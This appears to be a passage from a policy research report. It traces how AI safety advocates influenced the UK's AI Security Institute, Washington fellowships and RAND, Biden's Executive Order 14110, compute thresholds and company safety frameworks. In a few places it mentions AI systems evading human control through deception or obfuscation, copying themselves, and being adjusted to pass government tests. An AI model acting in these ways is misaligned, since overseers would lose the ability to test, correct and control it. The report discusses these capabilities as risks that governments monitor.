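Belfield, who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted in 2023 that the advocates had become more persuasive. He said existential-risk groups had petitioned the government for years, and added, "I just think the world's gotten worse". His statement is some evidence against the advocates' influence, because it goes against his side's interest. The government's denial that effective altruism had shaped its policy is weaker evidence.

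The evidence that advocates brought about the institute is circumstantial, though stronger than the evidence for FLI's influence on the French text of 2022. Advocates had proposed state monitoring two years earlier, they had regular access to Downing Street, and the taskforce turned to safety under a chairman who shared their fears. However, the AI Council had asked for testing on other grounds, and neither Hogarth nor TIME names an advocacy group's proposal that officials adopted. There is direct evidence of influence on the institute's early research, especially its tests for loss of control, because the taskforce's own reports name the safety organisations it worked with and recruited from.

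### Why there was no law

Some of the same people wanted binding rules. The July paper discussed licensing developers of the most powerful models, and Blair and Hague suggested that companies might be legally required to open their models to Sentinel. In August a House of Commons committee called for a narrow AI bill that autumn, but ministers declined to introduce one.

Ministers said the government had to understand AI before it could regulate it. The institute would supply that understanding, and a law might follow. Advocates had already made part of this argument. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark said that better measurement would speed up regulation, but also that it would let governments intervene "with a lighter touch". Once ministers had an institute, they could answer demands for action by pointing to it.

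An institute was also much easier to create than a law. DSIT could set it up within its existing budget and rules, whereas a law would have needed Parliament's time and a definition of the models it covered. The White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, had committed the government to relying on existing regulators. Donelan still described this approach as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety" in the government's February 2024 response to the consultation on the paper.

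In the summer of 2023, British officials asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. According to TIME, the companies refused, partly because other governments would then demand the same. Officials dropped the request after finding that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. They still wanted to prevent company staff from watching the tests and adjusting a model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. Officials concluded that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them. A government that depends on voluntary access has a reason not to threaten the companies with a law, even though a law could make access compulsory.

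Before winning the election of July 2024, Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. Within days of taking office, it asked Clifford for a plan to use AI for economic growth, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supported a narrow bill based on the companies' voluntary commitments, and recommended staying consistent with the United States and the EU as far as possible. Staying consistent with both became harder after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025 and American policy turned against regulation. Britain also had little power over the companies, most of which were based in America, and hoped for their investment.

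The grade for legislation is "none found", because Britain has no frontier AI law that advocates could have influenced, though they had much the same access as they had on the institute. They may have helped to get the promise of such a law into Labour's manifesto, and a record of who drafted that promise could one day show this.

### The institute since 2024

The institute has more money and staff than most bodies without legal powers. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued. In January 2025 TIME put the institute's public funding at £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. The taskforce had one researcher in June 2023. By early 2024, 22 more technical staff had joined, and the institute aimed to have a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It pays staff below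 the senior leadership up to £145,000, and some gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people familiar with the Gemini test told TIME that it had found no significant new risks. The institute often withholds its results and the companies' responses to them, citing security and trade secrets. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its tests have made any particular model safer.

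The institute's methods include red-teaming, in which specialists in weapons or hacking try to get a model to help them. It also runs human uplift studies, which resemble medical trials and measure whether people such as novices or computer science students do better at parts of a harmful task when they can use AI. A large improvement would suggest that the model puts dangerous work within reach of more people. The AI Security Institute says that none of its tests is a "government safety certificate".

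In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks to national security and on crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its original mandate had included biased outputs and discrimination. The institute continued to work on loss of control over AI. In February 2026 it announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems to their intended goals. The project had £27 million from the institute and its partners.

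The institute still depends on the companies' consent. The Star reported in May 2026 that it had no regulatory power and received no information about how the leading models were trained. Since 2025, the institute's website has named two directors with links to its beginnings. Adam Beaumont is a former senior AI official at GCHQ, whose director had joined the first advisory board, and de Zoete had set the institute up for Sunak.

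## Funded fellows, RAND and Biden's 2023 executive order

In London, a few advisers close to the prime minister could help start an institute. American advocates had two targets, Congress and the president, because power in Washington is divided, and Open Philanthropy had funded people close to both. Congress can pass lasting laws but seldom agrees on one. A president can act alone through an executive order, which directs how federal agencies use their existing powers, but the next president can cancel it.

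### How outsiders pay government staff

Congress has few staff who understand AI. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s during a drive for smaller government, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Company briefings now fill part of the gap, as do fellows, who work in a congressional office or an agency while an outside organization pays them.

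The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits cover these salaries, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023). In Congress, the House Ethics Committee expects an organisation with no ties to the member's office to run the fellowship and to put its sponsorship in writing. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021), a senator must judge whether a programme mainly serves the fellow's education or mainly gets the office's work done. According to the committee's *Supervisor’s Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), Senate offices must also report every quarter who pays the fellow. The report identifies the payer, but not necessarily the payer's own funders.

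Such fellowships are common. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists sponsors that focus on health, nutrition, child development and the Sikh community, among others. TechCongress, a non-profit in its 11th year, has placed 140 technology specialists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One fellow, Victoria Houed, helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, which shows that fellows can do substantial work. She also learned that committee seats, leadership posts and seniority mattered more in Congress than good ideas.

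The Horizon Institute for Public Service applied this model to AI and biotechnology. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He explained the fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then talk to possible hosts until they and an office agree on a match, and Horizon pays them to work there full-time for one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay far below what AI companies offer because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

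### Politico's charges and the replies

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen fellows working in Washington. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that would help write any AI law.

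Politico also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks that advise the government, and asked the organisations involved about the critics' charges. Mike Levine spoke for Open Philanthropy and Jeffrey Hiday for RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the government.

| Finding or charge | Reply |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy in effect created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows | Levine: it played no active role in screening, training or placing them |
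| Fellows work on subjects in which their funder has an interest | Zwetsloot: Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not screen for beliefs about AI risk and does not steer fellows to particular offices |
| CSET received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021 | CSET: it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations |
| RAND received $5.5 million for AI risks in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, for its chief executive to spend as he saw fit | Hiday: strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing RAND's conclusions |
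| The funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic create a conflict of interest | Levine: neither the funders nor the grantees are out for financial gain |

Horizon's claim that it does not screen for beliefs is only partly convincing. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme can attract people worried about these risks, because the funder's reputation affects who applies.

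The fellows worked for both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reports that some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. It also casts doubt on Horizon's financial independence. Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit.

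Tim Stretton, who studies congressional oversight at a watchdog group, told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", but the money came from a foundation, not an AI company. The link to industry was less direct. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on the company's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, had a stronger objection. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from, and thought that paying them through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the ties to Open Philanthropy.

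The senators' offices mostly played down the fellows' work. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's office said his fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to deny that outsiders write their policies, so these statements are weak evidence either way.

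Technology companies had far more lobbyists. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). But a fellow works on a senator's staff, while a lobbyist has to persuade that staff from outside, so comparing budgets understates the influence a fellowship can bring.

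### The licensing proposal as a test

A licensing law would have required companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI, a requirement that neither the EU nor Britain has imposed. The proposal is a good test of the network's power over Congress because one member of the network recorded what he wanted and whom he had approached.

Jeff Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND and, according to Politico, a well-known effective altruist. On 19 April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, a licensing proposal intended to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties" and that it was not a RAND report. He asked the recipients to keep the proposal and his name off the public internet. Hiday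 confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not final.

Others soon argued for licensing in public. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for an agency that would license the most powerful models. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, testified before the House Science Committee (2023) in June. Politico reports that he recommended licensing there and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, also favoured licensing.

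On 8 September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, published a framework for an AI law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Companies would be liable in court for harm. The framework also covered export controls, disclosure to users and the protection of children.

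The order of events fits the claim that Alstott's proposal helped produce the licensing clause, and he had tried to reach the right people. But nobody has shown that Blumenthal's or Hawley's staff were among his 40 readers, and his text is not public, so its wording can't be compared with the framework's. Altman is at least as likely a source, since he made the same request directly, on camera, to the two senators who wrote the framework. The senators were also drawing on older complaints about technology companies, as the sections on facial recognition, liability and children show.

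Alstott's effect on Mitt Romney is better documented. Alstott testified about AI and biological weapons to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. Romney, who was evidently already worried, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The following April, Romney and three colleagues published a framework on extreme AI risks, and in December 2024 they introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

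Several obstacles help explain why Congress has not passed a licensing law. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was an outline, which a committee would have had to turn into a bill and get through a Senate where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes. Schumer chose a slower route, holding closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 he, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI and left regulation to the committees. The committees were to consider when developers should have to test a model before release, but the roadmap did not propose licences.

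The roadmap is evidence against the stronger claims about Horizon. Schumer's three lieutenants each had a Horizon fellow, and two of those fellows worked on AI. If the fellows were there to win a licensing law, these offices gave them their best chance, but the roadmap did not propose one.

Licensing also lacked a coalition. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who studies present harms, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, which would entrench them. Levine argued, by contrast, that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller developers. Even Anthropic was not in favour of licensing. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that it "looks like picking winners". The EU's general-purpose rules had support from digital-rights groups and small businesses as well as safety advocates, whereas in Washington the safety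 and ethics communities were on opposite sides.

Republicans then won control of Congress and the White House in the November 2024 elections. Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme, but it has not become law. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models, so Congress was still working out its approach three years after Alstott's email. By then, an association with effective altruism had become a liability in much of Washington. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Defense Department post from mid-September that demanded "Americanism, not effective altruism".

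The evidence that advocates influenced the licensing clause in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework is circumstantial, and Altman's testimony weakens it. We found no evidence that they influenced any federal legislation in force. The Washington Examiner suggests that fellows may have had more influence on export controls. Senator Jim Banks, whose office hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill, but the final version left it out.

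### What the order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Section 4 deals with safety and security, and contains nearly everything that safety advocates cared about:

- Reporting: developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. The duty began at 10^26 operations of training compute.
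- Computing: owners of very large computing clusters had to report them, and the Commerce Department was to propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models.
- Biosecurity: agencies had to study how AI could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders for dangerous sequences.
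- Testing: NIST had to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely.
- Other security work: agencies had to assess risks to critical infrastructure, find ways to label AI-generated content and consult the public on models whose weights anyone can download.

Sections 5 to 11 of the order covered other subjects. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers and report on help for people who lost jobs to AI. Agencies had to address discrimination caused by software used in criminal justice, welfare, hiring and housing. The White House budget office had to review the personal data that agencies bought from brokers. Other provisions covered consumers and patients, visas and research, the government's own use of AI, and cooperation with other countries.

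Biden could not create a licensing system by himself, because no law gave him that power. To require the reports, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to tell officials what they were doing but did not need permission to do it. Compared with Alstott's proposal, the order gave advocates the part of their programme that a president could enact without Congress.

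The order's reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Any security official might have listed the first two. The third reflects a fear that came from AI safety researchers, though by October 2023 it had spread well beyond them.

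### RAND's part in the drafting

Before the order appeared, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week", the Washington Examiner reports. As chief executive, he had reason to flatter his staff, but he was not addressing donors or the public, and the order did come out.

In December, Politico published a second article, on RAND's role in the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), summarised it in a letter to Matheny the following September. By this account, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller contribution, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank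 RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Hiday also defended the practice in general, saying that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers.

Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and the White House had been working on it since at least July. He may already have been helping with the draft and repeated in his testimony what he knew the order would contain, or the drafters may have reached the same conclusions without him.

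The letter is also a partisan document. Cruz presented the order mainly as a plan to control speech, although the reporting rules in Section 4 concern training, security and testing. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", because its money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But two of his requests were good. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order, with answers due by 27 September 2024. A complete answer with the drafts attached would settle most of the remaining disputes.

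In December 2023 the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about how it was carrying out the work assigned to it by Biden's executive order. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connects the letter to worries about research from groups like RAND. The committee's inquiry concerned events after Biden signed the order, although it is sometimes cited as an investigation of RAND's role in drafting it.

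### Company commitments and White House staff

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to let outsiders help test their models before release, to check for biological and cyber risks and for models' ability to copy themselves, to share information about dangers, and to protect unreleased model weights. Much of Section 4 of the executive order could have come from these commitments.

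Sella Nevo, who directs a RAND centre on biological and technological threats, answered the charge against RAND by telling VentureBeat that the commitments had already included the order's provisions on securing model weights, months before his team's report on the subject. He said that neither he nor his centre had known about the order, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it unrelated to security. This is a good defence of his own team, but it doesn't cover Alstott, who also worked on the report and had his own contacts in government.

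The commitments do not explain everything in Section 4 either. The companies had not agreed to report their training plans to the Commerce Department, and no AI developer could have promised to screen orders for DNA. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Part of the order | Possible sources besides RAND | Reported link to RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on training and tests | Company commitments, for the tests only | Politico's account of written drafts for Section 4 |
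| Protection of model weights | Company commitments | The same account; Nevo denies that his centre had a part |
| DNA screening | Federal guidance to DNA suppliers since 2010 | The same account; RAND also had a biosecurity grant |
| Civil rights | The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | None |
| Workers and privacy | The Blueprint, trade unions and privacy groups | None |

White House staff could have written most of the order without help. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, said Biden had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The staff could also build on their own earlier documents, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Blueprint, is one of the harshest critics of the focus on extinction, and his work is a much more likely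 source for the order's civil-rights section than anything from RAND.

The White House had ties to the safety network, however. Matheny had overseen technology and national security policy there until 2022, and Alstott had worked with him. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, came from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely. Ideas that look like the staff's own may therefore have come from research that Open Philanthropy had funded years earlier. Such influence would be real, but slow and hard to trace. RAND's access also did not depend on the 2023 grants, since Matheny and Alstott already knew the officials.

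Most other safety groups in Washington were too new to have had much effect. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes several that had appeared in the months before the order. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute opened in August and said it had met two dozen lawmakers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which ultimately drew on Open Philanthropy funding, published its first research in late September.

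The evidence that safety advocates influenced Section 4 is direct. Beyond access and matching text, RAND's chief executive claimed a part in the order, and its spokesperson conceded one when the subject had become embarrassing. The grade applies to the section's drafting in general, because no published draft shows which sentences came from RAND. The evidence is only circumstantial for any single provision, such as DNA screening, and for the claim that the order would have had no reporting duty without RAND. For the sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, the grade is "none found".

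### What the revocation ended

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

The reporting duty ended at once. The Commerce Department had begun demanding reports from developers in early 2024, and in September it had proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it never finished it. The instructions on civil rights, workers and privacy lapsed too. In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quotes, two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider "more permanent legislative approaches".

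Some of the work outlasted the order because agencies had already finished it or because the new administration wanted it. NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, published in July 2024, remained available. The institute that the Commerce Department set up after the order also continued, under another name. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers in each agency and a set of minimum safeguards for uses with serious consequences.

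DNA screening remained a federal goal under Trump. In May 2025 he ordered officials to revise or replace Biden's screening framework, and his AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen their customers. Biosecurity appeals to national security officials of both parties, and the measure costs AI companies nothing. The compute threshold also survived, because state legislators copied it into laws that a president cannot revoke.

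## Computing thresholds and company safety frameworks, traced from research papers to law

Biden's order and the AI Act both used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a developer has extra duties. The EU's Code of Practice and California law call for safety frameworks for dangerous capabilities. Researchers proposed both thresholds and frameworks before any government adopted them. They are good cases for judging influence, because a number or a phrase is easier to trace from a paper into a law than a general worry about catastrophe.

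### Estimating the computation in a training run

A regulator would ideally identify a dangerous model before its developer trains it, because thieves can steal a finished model and nobody can recall one whose weights are online. But nobody can reliably predict what a planned model will be able to do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that CLTR presented in Downing Street, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues considered using the amount of training computation as a substitute for that prediction. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, and developers plan the amount carefully because it is expensive, so the figure is available before training and hard to dispute. A high threshold also spares small firms and universities, which could least afford to comply.

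The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, with about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Some newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.

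For a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nine times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 10% below the American order's 10^26. With 17 trillion tokens, the same model would have crossed the American threshold too.

These thresholds measure the total number of operations in a training run, although journalists often describe them as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, as in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024). The American order set a separate threshold for speed, requiring owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

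Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated the cost of reaching the thresholds. He assumed that an H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, would reach 40% of its theoretical speed and cost $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or $104 million after adding 50% for bugs and failed runs. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much.

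### Chip export controls

The idea of governing AI through hardware predates these thresholds. In *The AI Triad* (2020), Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, described modern AI as a product of algorithms, data and computing power. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers, so a government can restrict access to them. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), his CSET colleague Saif Khan recommended that the United States and its allies limit China's access to the machines that make advanced chips. Both men later worked in Biden's White House.

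On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chip-making machines and the fastest AI chips. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, whose connections were just slow enough to fall outside the rule, and the department closed that loophole a year later.

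The evidence that CSET influenced the export controls is circumstantial and not strong. Its researchers had recommended similar measures, and some of them had moved into government. But American officials had been tightening controls on Chinese technology companies since 2019, and the Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule mainly by China's military use of AI and supercomputers. CSET's work may help explain why officials saw computation as something a government could measure and restrict, but a limit on chip speed can't explain why 10^26 was chosen as a threshold.

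### The source of 10^26

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold. That was probably more than anyone had used to train a model by then, and they estimated that the computation would cost about $100 million. They suggested exempting every model below the threshold, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. But they described several ways to define a frontier model and gave no "definite recommendation".

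Biden signed his order with the same figure less than four months later. The match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because anyone who wanted a round number just above the computing used to train the largest existing models would probably have picked 10^26.

One phrase in the order is much harder to explain by chance. Anderljung and colleagues listed "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among their examples of dangerous capabilities. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes a clause on evading human control that ends "through means of deception or obfuscation". Both lists begin with models that could help non-experts design and synthesise weapons. The drafters very likely had the paper, or some text based on it, in front of them.

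This still doesn't show that advocates were responsible. Company staff were among the paper's 24 contributors, and their employers were negotiating voluntary commitments with the White House that summer. Its acknowledgements list Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, who were both at Open Philanthropy at some point, as well as Clark and CSET's Helen Toner. Any of these people could have passed the text to an official. The evidence that the paper influenced the definition is therefore circumstantial, though it is the closest match in wording in the American case, and the circumstantial evidence on the number alone is much weaker.

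The order also required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. This lower threshold must have come from another source, because Anderljung and colleagues had left such specialised models out of their definition, thinking that more targeted rules would suit them better.

### Why the EU chose a lower number

Compute entered the negotiations on the AI Act late. In September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed tiers and recommended using training compute to distinguish them until better measures were available. The commentary *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26. It also attributes the idea of regulating by compute to the Centre for the Governance of AI, but its footnote cites a 2022 paper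 that measured the growth of training compute and did not propose a rule.

The Spanish presidency's draft, published by the Council of the European Union, set a computing threshold of 10^26. About a week later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December lowered it to 10^25 and removed the draft's other automatic trigger, the number of business users.

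These two changes may be connected. Google had asked negotiators in October not to count users, arguing that a model with few users in critical sectors could do more harm than a popular one used for trivial tasks. Without the user test, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no existing model. That would have been hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those matching or exceeding the most advanced models. The European Commission similarly says that the 10^25 threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models.

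The threshold in the American order was meant to give officials advance notice of the next generation of models, while the EU's was meant to put duties on the developers of the current one.

Some Europeans thought even 10^25 was too high. In December 2023, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) called for stricter rules from 10^24 FLOP. It estimated that even Parliament's demanding Article 28b would cost developers between 0.07% and 1.34% of their total investment in a model. Hacker (2023), a law professor, commented the day after the deal that the threshold covered only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others. Clark, by contrast, guessed that Mistral's largest model had already crossed 10^25 and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had planned.

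The evidence that advocates got compute into the AI Act is circumstantial. The Future Society had asked for it and was active in Brussels. No evidence was found that advocates were behind the figure of 10^25. No published draft or testimony identifies who asked for the tenfold cut from 10^26, and the advocate on record had wanted a lower number. A compromise between 10^24 and 10^26 would explain the figure as well as advocacy does.

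### Objections to counting computation

A fixed threshold becomes less accurate every year because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same computation. A model below the threshold in 2026 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged this from the start and suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation.

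Companies' growing budgets create the opposite pressure. More developers can afford 10^25 FLOP each year, so the EU's stricter tier covers more of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 models above that level by mid-2025, so Clark's prediction was better than Hacker's estimate might have suggested. Industry has asked the EU to raise the number. France had already made regular updates a condition of its support for the Act, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act member states give green light to political agreement*. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, a power it could use to lower the threshold over concerns about dangerous capabilities or raise it to reduce burdens on business.

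A further problem is that the formula leaves out computation after training. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have made models better at hard problems by letting them compute for longer before they answer. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computation. Google's lobbying paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* cited distillation in 2023.

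Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit research arm of the AI company Cohere, became one of the most prominent critics of compute thresholds. She wrote in July 2024 that, as then implemented, they were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", ABC News reports. A year earlier she had been one of the 24 contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*, though according to the paper, contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. The investor Ben Horowitz objected on different grounds, asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

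Defenders make modest claims for the thresholds. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told ABC News that the FLOP count was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bill, valued it for excluding models that existing tests had already shown to be fairly harmless. This defense answers Horowitz well, since these thresholds trigger reports and tests and don't forbid anyone to train a model. It answers Hooker less well, because a filter fails if it misses small but dangerous models.

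Regulators have mostly kept the same thresholds but changed which computing counts toward them. The December 2023 compromise had already added the word "cumulative" so that a developer could not avoid the EU threshold by splitting training into stages. This did not settle what happens when one company modifies another's model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office treats the modifying company as the provider of a systemic-risk model if its modifications use more than a third of the threshold. The AI Office knew of no modification that large when it proposed the rule. California's law likewise counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with the original training run.

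The Commission now also uses compute to help identify general-purpose models. The AI Office could not draw up a precise list of what such a model must be able to do, so its 2025 guidelines combine training compute with the kinds of content the model handles (Steptoe, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*). The AI Office accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, and CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warned in November 2025 that the thresholds might quickly stop tracking risk. A threshold can still be useful for deciding which developers to question first, as long as officials can add models that fall below it, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do.

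### From a testing group to sixteen companies

Safety frameworks are based on what a model can do, so they avoid some of these problems. *Frontier AI Regulation* already contained the basic idea, proposing that the results of risk assessments should determine whether a developer could release a model freely, release it with safeguards or not release it at all. It also cited a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

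ARC Evals, the testing organisation that became METR in December 2023, turned this into a policy that companies could adopt, which it called a responsible scaling policy. A company would say in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections. If a model went beyond those capabilities, the company would stop deploying it or stop building more powerful models until the protections improved.

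Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals explained the idea to the public. It sorted models into AI safety levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own security and testing requirements, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could meet those requirements. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help and said the group's framework had inspired its approach.

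The British government spread the idea to other companies within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October it issued *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a list of nine practices for them to consider. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which companies would set risk thresholds in advance, decide what protection each one required, and prepare to pause if that protection was not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks over the next seven months.

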